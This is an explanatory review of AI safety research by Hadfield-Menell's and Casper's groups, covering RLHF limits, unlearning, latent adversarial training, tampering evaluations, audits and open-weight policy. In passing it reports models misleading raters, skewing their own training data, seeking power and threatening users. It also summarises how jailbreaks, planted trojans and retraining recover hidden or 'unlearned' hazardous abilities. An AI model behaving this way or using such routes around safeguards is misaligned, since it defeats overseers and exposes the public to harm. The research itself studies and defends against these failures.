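−β × KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β × H(π) − β × H(π, π_ref)

The entropy H(π) is high when the model spreads its probability over many answers. The cross-entropy H(π, π_ref) is high when the model gives answers to which the original model assigned low probability. Because β multiplies both, lowering it to let the model move further from the original also weakens the reward for variety. Soft Preference Learning gives the entropy its own weight, α. In the example, A is then 4^(1/α) times as likely as B, and setting α to 1 reproduces the 80/20 split.

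In practice, the method worked best somewhere between ordinary RLHF and a proportional split, because quality fell when α was high. Slocum and colleagues illustrate this with an α twice as large as β. If β is 0.1, A is still 1,024 (4^5) times as likely as B, whereas an 80/20 split would make it four times as likely. Some exaggeration of the majority's preference may be desirable, because not every disagreement reflects a minority view worth preserving. Raters disagreed 37 percent of the time in one of the training datasets, and Slocum and colleagues note that much of this is probably random error.

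They compared their method with direct preference optimisation, a shortcut that aims at the same optimum as RLHF without a separate reward model. The usual way to get more varied answers from such a model is to raise its temperature, which makes each word more random and soon produces nonsense. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off between variety and quality on all nine combinations of measures. It also beat standard training by 10 percent on the hardest problems in a set of school mathematics questions when the model had 128 attempts at each. Variety helps here because repeated attempts are of little use if they are alike. Standard training did best on easy and medium problems. All these experiments used versions of one fairly small model, Mistral 7B.

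Hadfield-Menell also co-wrote two papers on different stages of RLHF. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2024) analyses the reward model as a kind of election under the Borda count, a voting rule that awards points by rank. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) found that a model can skew the preference data collected from its own answers, so that RLHF amplifies a bias the raters never favoured.

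### Can a questionnaire reveal a model's values?

To tell whether a model reflects a range of views, researchers need some way to measure the views it expresses. They often give it surveys written for people. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested this practice on five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They identified three assumptions behind it:

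- **Stability:** a model's cultural leanings do not depend on trivial details of the test.
- **Extrapolability:** agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on others.
- **Steerability:** a prompt can make the model answer like people from a particular culture.

The stability tests changed only the presentation of the questions, for example by reversing the order of the options or asking for an option's number instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted the models' answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the survey. In another experiment, models judged job applicants' cover letters that had been rewritten to sound, say, more individualist or collectivist. Asking for an explanation before the rating significantly changed the results on three of the six cultural dimensions.

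Extrapolation was unreliable for people as well as models. The paper compared groupings of 65 countries based on one or a few of the six dimensions with a grouping based on all six. With few dimensions, the match was close to chance.

To test steerability, they asked the models to answer 180 questions as people from each of the 15 countries would. The average distance between a model's answers and a country's was 6.14 times the average distance between two countries. An automatically optimised prompt reduced this to 1.94, which still left the models' answers further from the target country's than another country's answers were on average.

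Khan and colleagues then re-examined a much-discussed finding by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. The original experiment made the model choose between two options. When Khan and colleagues added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison among 11 countries. When they removed it, a ranking of countries reappeared.

The apparent ranking depends on the format of the question, but the model may still be biased. Training may have taught it to answer sensitive questions neutrally while leaving a bias that appears when a task forces a choice. The paper doesn't reject surveys altogether. It recommends that researchers register their designs in advance and look for ways their own results could fail.

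Their findings also complicate the case for Soft Preference Learning, because a model that reproduces an 80/20 split on one wording of a question may not do so on another.

### Contracts between selfish agents

In an assistance game, the person and the machine share a reward. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) study agents that each pursue their own reward. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, given here with different numbers from the paper's. Two agents get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each agent gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1 each.

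Now suppose that they sign a contract under which any defector pays the other agent 3. If both defect, the payments cancel out.

| An agent's own choice | Payoff if the other cooperates | Payoff if the other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, no contract | 3 | 0 |
| Defect, no contract | 5 | 1 |
| Cooperate, with contract | 3 | 3 |
| Defect, with contract | 2 | 1 |

Under the contract, both agents can still defect, but each does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. They have a reason to sign because they can expect 3 each with the contract and only 1 each without it.

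In the general model, one agent proposes a contract, which takes effect only if all the others accept. The contract transfers reward between agents based on their actions, without changing the total. The paper proves that if the agents can observe the full state of the game and the proposer has a rich enough set of contracts to choose from, every subgame-perfect equilibrium achieves the highest possible total reward. In such an equilibrium, no agent could gain by changing its strategy at any point in the game. Allowing agents to give each other rewards without a contract does not have this effect, because no agent is committed to giving them.

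The highest total may not be divided fairly. A contract can include a payment for signing, so the proposer in the example could demand 2. The other agent would be left with 1, no more than it gets by refusing, and the proposer would have 5. In the theorem, the proposer always takes the whole gain this way. System designers could limit the transfers, but that might lower the total. The guarantee can also fail if more than one agent may propose contracts.

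Christoffersen and colleagues tested contracts in several simulated games. In one, agents eat apples that grow only if someone cleans a nearby river, and cleaning earns nothing. A contract lets the others pay the cleaner for each piece of rubbish removed. Standard learning methods did poorly on the larger versions of this game, probably because the agents initially misjudged what each contract was worth. So the researchers first trained the agents under randomly chosen contracts, then let them propose and accept their own. In the more complex games, agents trained this way did at least as well as a single controller running all the agents, except in a two-agent game with so much food that there was little conflict to resolve.

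The researchers wrote the possible contracts by hand for each game, which would be hard to do for messier problems. They also assumed perfect enforcement. A contract in the model changes the agents' rewards directly, so no agent can break it. Outside a simulation, someone has to find out who defected and penalize them.

### Law and institutions

Yew's papers with Hadfield-Menell examine incentives from a legal perspective. The group lists *A Penalty Default Approach to Preemptive Harm Disclosure and Mitigation for AI Systems* (2022), which uses the idea of a penalty default from contract law. This is a rule that applies unless the parties agree on something else, and is unattractive enough to give the better-informed party a reason to disclose what it knows. *Break It Till You Make It* (2023) is about the limits of copyright liability when developers pre-train general models. It won a spotlight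 award at a workshop on generative AI and law. Yew has also worked with the group on policy for recommendation platforms.

Hadfield-Menell's other main link to law is his work with Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist. They and Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind helped write a 2022 paper, led by Raphael Köster, which found that artificial agents learned to obey and enforce rules better when some of the rules were arbitrary. Hadfield-Menell, Hadfield and Leibo also gave a tutorial in 2024 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

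In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Gillian Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell propose a technical research agenda on "normative competence" and "normative institutions". They argue that democracies will stay resilient only if AI agents can choose behaviour that mirrors that of the people in them. This is a considerably wider task than learning one person's reward function, and the essay does not yet offer a method for it.

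## What did Stephen Casper's research with the group find, and where has it led?

In 2023, Stephen Casper led a broad survey of what can go wrong with RLHF, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Casper, Davies and colleagues wrote that companies knew about many of the method's flaws but that little public work had set them out systematically. The survey's 32 authors included Hadfield-Menell, his former adviser Anca Dragan and several members of the MIT group.

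### What RLHF cannot fix

The survey describes 23 problems and sorts them by whether they arise in the human feedback, the reward model, or the policy, which is the model being trained. Two of them come from training the reward model and the policy together. The survey labels ten of the 23 "fundamental", meaning that a full solution would no longer be a form of RLHF. Casper and his co-authors call this distinction soft, and it rests on their judgement.

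Four of the ten problems concern feedback. People are bad at judging performance on hard tasks, and a model can mislead them. Budgets force a choice between the quality and the quantity of feedback, and richer kinds of feedback take more effort to give. Another four concern the reward model. One person's values may not fit into a reward function, and a single function cannot represent people who disagree. A reward model can also generalise wrongly from correct data, and optimising an imperfect one tends to produce high scores for bad results. The last two concern the policy, which can fail in new conditions even if every reward in training was correct, and which may have an incentive to seek power.

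An example from the survey shows how comparisons lose information. Suppose a rater always values option A at 1. The rater values option B at 10 in 40 percent of cases, but in the rest overlooks its merits and values it at 0. B is worth 4 on average, but A wins 60 percent of the comparisons, so the reward model learns to score A higher.

The survey draws on Hadfield-Menell's earlier work in several places. It cites his theorem with Simon Zhuang as a reason to expect that optimising an imperfect reward model will produce bad results by default, and it recommends analysing RLHF as an assistance game in which the machine can ask for feedback. It also lists what companies should disclose to auditors, such as how they chose their raters and handled disagreement.

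Two of the co-authors, Stewart Slocum and Anand Siththaranjan, later wrote papers with Hadfield-Menell about two problems on the list: the loss of variety and the merging of different people's preferences. Researchers still cite the survey, for example in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026), but citations do not show whether companies changed what they do.

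### Removed or only hidden?

RLHF had not stopped jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse, possibly because training hides a harmful ability without removing it. Casper and Hadfield-Menell studied this possibility partly through unlearning, which is training meant to remove specific knowledge or abilities from a model.

In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) retested a well-known attempt to make a small model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, forget the world of Harry Potter. Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich had retrained the model on text with the distinctive names and details replaced by generic ones. They measured its "familiarity" with the books by how well it continued passages about them, and found a drop of 77 percent.

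Some of this held up, and the altered model also remained less familiar with the books than the original in Spanish and Russian. But Lynch and colleagues suspected that the familiarity measure favoured the method, because a high score requires names that the model had learned to avoid. The altered model did better than the original on short trivia questions. Simple classifiers could also read the answers to easy questions from its internal activations as accurately as from the original's. Further training on about a tenth of the books' text brought its familiarity close to the original level, though this is weaker evidence that it had kept the knowledge, because the text could have taught it again. The altered model had also lost some knowledge of related subjects, such as English mythology. These results cover only one model and one unlearning method.

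Latent adversarial training is an attempt to reach the ability itself. Ordinary adversarial training finds inputs that make a model fail and trains it to behave well on them, so it works best on failures that developers can find. The latent version disturbs the model's internal activations instead. Suppose that f turns an input x into activations and g turns the activations into an output. Training then solves

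min over θ of Σ [ max over δ of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) ], with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here θ is the model's parameters, y is the desired output, L measures the error, and ε limits the size of the disturbance δ. The inner step finds the most damaging disturbance, and the outer step adjusts the model to perform well despite it. This may let developers provoke a failure from inside the model even if they don't know which input would trigger it.

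In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) tested the method on an image classifier, a text classifier and Llama-2-7B-Chat. They planted trojans in each model, which are hidden rules that make it misbehave when its input contains a trigger, and then retrained it on clean data. For the image classifier, latent training improved the trade-off between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under 18 unfamiliar kinds of attack by 68 percent more than ordinary adversarial training did. For the text classifier, the advantage was only about 1 percent. For Llama, latent training removed trojans better with one dataset and worse with another, and some settings of either method entrenched them. Other researchers had used latent adversarial training on image models since at least 2018, and Casper and colleagues thank three people who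 wrote earlier posts about it.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used a disturbance that pushes the model towards a specific bad output, not just away from the good one. The most successful of six kinds of attack worked 48.8 percent of the time on the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 14.3 percent after ordinary refusal training, and 6.8 percent after the new training. Accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell from 63.8 to 61.3 percent. Some of the gain may come from a related technique the team added at the same time. They could still jailbreak the model by hand.

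The method also weakened trojans that other researchers had planted in five models. In one, the harmlessness score with the trigger present rose from −6.95 to −1.27 with standard training and to 2.78 with latent training. Sheshadri and colleagues tested only keyword triggers, in models with fewer than ten billion parameters, so they go too far in suggesting that this solves the problem of "sleeper agents", models whose hidden behaviour survives safety training.

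Their unlearning results were less encouraging. Retraining on just two text samples closed 74.7 percent of the gap between the altered model and the original after standard unlearning, and 59.9 percent after unlearning with latent training.

### Testing a model by altering it

If training only hides an ability, testers who rely on prompts may miss it. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Che, Casper and colleagues compared five prompt-based attacks with six that alter a model's activations or weights. They used eight unlearning methods to suppress hazardous biological knowledge in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saved eight versions of the model from each method. With one more model from another team, they had 65 in total.

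Good unlearning removes the target knowledge and leaves everything else alone, so they scored each model as follows:

score = (fall in accuracy on hazardous questions − fall in general ability) / (original accuracy − chance)

The original model answered 70 percent of the hazardous questions correctly, and guessing would give 25 percent. A method called representation rerouting reduced accuracy on these questions to 26 percent and general ability by about one point. The method's score is therefore (0.44 − 0.01)/0.45, or 0.96 out of 1. The table shows how some of the methods performed.

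| Unlearning method | Score | Accuracy before attack | After the best prompt-based attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 0.96 | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 0.95 | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random misdirection | 0.84 | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Random misdirection with latent adversarial training | 0.73 | 32% | 39% | 64% |
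| Tamper attack resistance | 0.09 | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Representation rerouting appeared to remove almost everything when tested with prompts alone, but tampering recovered most of it. Retraining for at most 16 steps restored more than 30 percentage points of accuracy for every method that preserved general ability. Tamper attack resistance held up best, but the resulting model struggled to write fluently. Adding latent adversarial training to random misdirection did not help here, despite the earlier results.

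Che and colleagues also asked whether tampering can warn developers of prompt-based attacks that nobody has invented yet. In 64 of the 65 models, the better of two retraining attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt-based attack. In 60 of the 65, it also did at least as well as a private attack run by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Tampering therefore gives a useful, cautious estimate of how much prompt-based attacks could recover, but not a guaranteed upper limit. The evidence is also limited because every model came from the same original.

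Other teams have reached similar conclusions about unlearning. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) found that retraining on harmless data restored the unwanted abilities. Jakub Łucki and colleagues separately concluded that existing methods mainly obscure knowledge, according to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026). But in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025), some methods better resisted retraining on the forgotten subject, while others better resisted retraining on unrelated material. Worst-case testing has also spread. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) adds accuracy under the most effective of several jailbreaks to the standard measures.

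### What auditors need to see

An outside auditor who can only send prompts to a company's model cannot run most of these tests. Casper, Ezell and colleagues had already argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that serious audits need more than this "black-box" access. They distinguish it from "white-box" access to a model's weights and activations, and from "outside-the-box" access to its training data, documentation and internal test results.

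They mainly argue that prompts can reveal a failure but can never rule one out. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot tailors its answers to a user's politics. The auditor can only collect examples with prompts, but with access to the model's activations, they can check whether it represents the user's politics at all. If it doesn't, that is stronger evidence that the chatbot won't tailor its answers to them.

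Companies worry that giving auditors deeper access would leak their models. Casper and colleagues propose letting auditors run tests remotely without copying the weights, or having them work on site, as nuclear inspectors do. Financial auditing provides a precedent for legally requiring auditors to keep what they learn confidential. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has yet worked out how to make remote access both flexible and secure.

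*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a more favourable view of prompts. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, and notes that black-box tests work on any kind of model, show how the system behaves and carry less risk than deeper access. It leaves open when auditors need more access, a question the tampering study partly answers. Adding tampering results to a statistical model with four predictors raised the correlation between predicted and actual worst-case performance under prompt-based attacks from 0.77 to 0.83. That gain is modest for a system that outsiders can only prompt, but tampering tests matter more when outsiders can modify the model, because prompts do not test the main risk there.

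### Should regulation wait for evidence?

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) considers what governments should do while evidence about AI's risks is still incomplete. It criticizes, among other work, a 2024 article in which Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies.

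They reply that the existing evidence is skewed. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Subtle harms are hard to measure, unprecedented ones leave no evidence before they happen, and the industry funds or employs many of the researchers. The paper also criticises the 2024 article for leaving out the industry ties of five of its authors.

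Their proposal depends on the difference between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation, which governs how developers work, for example by requiring them to register large models, assess risks or report incidents. A lack of evidence can be a fair reason to delay substantive regulation, but it is a reason to adopt process regulation, because process regulation produces evidence. The paper lists 15 goals for process regulation. By its count, in February 2025 the EU had fully met nine, and the United States and the UK one each.

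Most of the goals concern documentation. Lawyers often advise companies not to write down dangers, because the documents could be used against them in court. If every developer had to keep such records and courts could compare them, companies would have a reason to deal with the dangers they found.

Casper and colleagues answer the complaint that the rules are burdensome by saying that leading developers have already promised to do much of what the rules require. They also address the fear that the rules will lead to stricter ones, which they say would happen only if the new evidence persuaded policymakers.

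A stronger reply is that the two sides are closer than the paper suggests, and that process rules need evidence too. Bommasani and his co-authors reserved their high standard for highly committal policies, and they also called for incident reporting and monitoring, though without giving regulators a specific role. Registration also needs a threshold, usually the cost of a model or the computing power used to train it, and Casper and colleagues accept that both can be poor guides to risk. They call the burden of unnecessary paperwork negligible beside the dangers of AI. It would be fairer to compare that burden with how much the paperwork would reduce those dangers, which they do not estimate. Measures that impose little burden, such as protection for whistleblowers, are still easy to justify, but it is less clear that all 15 are.

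### Models that nobody can recall

Research on open-weight models, whose public parameters let anyone run and alter them, combines the technical and the policy work. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), first released in 2025, sets out 16 unsolved problems. Bommasani is a co-author.

OpenAI was able to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model was closed, but it cannot withdraw its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million downloads a month when the paper was written. Users can also switch off any filters that come with an open model, so safeguards have to be part of the model itself.

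Developers of such safeguards often report that they withstand thousands of examples of hostile retraining. When other teams test them, the best withstand only several hundred steps. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data looks more promising. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues showed in 2025 that filtering can produce models that resist thousands of steps, and that the filtering takes less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training. But their filter discarded many harmless documents, and the filtered model could still answer dangerous questions if someone supplied a textbook. Filtering seems to work better for whole fields of science than for general tendencies such as toxicity. An attacker may be able to run even thousands of steps in minutes for tens of dollars, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether any safeguard can be a serious barrier.

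They also want developers to test how a model behaves after tampering, and to widen access in stages before a full release. When they wrote, they knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with hostile retraining before release. After release, researchers need ways to trace which models were derived from which. Much of this is a research agenda, and some options are far from practical. For example, encryption that lets people use a model without seeing its weights currently works only for models thousands of times smaller than the leading ones.

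In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) study harm that is already happening. They find that a few open-weight video generators, including Wan 2.x and HunyuanVideo, account for a disproportionate share of sexual AI video online, and that a few websites, such as Civitai, distribute most of the altered versions of these models. They conclude that developers who don't filter sexual content effectively, and the sites that host the models, shape how people misuse them. This concentration shows where to intervene, but not how much abuse would stop if one developer filtered better, because some users would move to another model.

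### From MIT to Harvard

Casper finished his doctorate at MIT and did a research residency at the UK AI Security Institute. He holds a public policy post at the Harvard Kennedy School. He also writes for the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on AI risks led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and is a lead writer for the Singapore Consensus, which sets out priorities for AI safety research. In May 2026, the research organisation RAND published a piece by him and co-authors on evaluating open-weight models, according to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, where he is a faculty associate.

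He also trains other researchers. Lynch, Guo and Aidan Ewart, who shared first authorship of the Harry Potter study, worked on it in the MATS programme, where Casper now leads a research stream. Its topics include open-weight safeguards, AI incidents and technical loopholes in laws. In his description for MATS, he writes that "almost all AI research has little to no practical value" and asks for projects with a clear plan for having an effect.

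Casper's interest in finding flaws seems to be largely his own. Before his doctorate, he worked in Gabriel Kreiman's laboratory at Harvard and at CHAI in Berkeley. In an early profile, the Future of Life Institute, which funded his doctoral work, described his main interest as tools for making AI more interpretable and robust. Kreiman co-wrote two of Casper's 2022 papers on attacks against neural networks, and the Algorithmic Alignment Group lists both. Hadfield-Menell's influence is also harder to trace because Casper could have learned about assistance games at CHAI before he joined the group.

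Hadfield-Menell's influence can be seen in the ideas the papers borrow. The RLHF survey discusses assistance games, and the paper on audits mentions penalty defaults, the legal device that Rui-Jie Yew and Hadfield-Menell had applied to AI in 2022. He is a co-author of all the main papers here, but the clearest record of who did what, in Sheshadri and colleagues, credits him and Casper equally with advising. Casper also helped write that paper, and the fellows ran the experiments. Hadfield-Menell seems to have given Casper a setting where technical and legal work belonged together, while Casper chose most of the problems and, increasingly, the people who worked on them.
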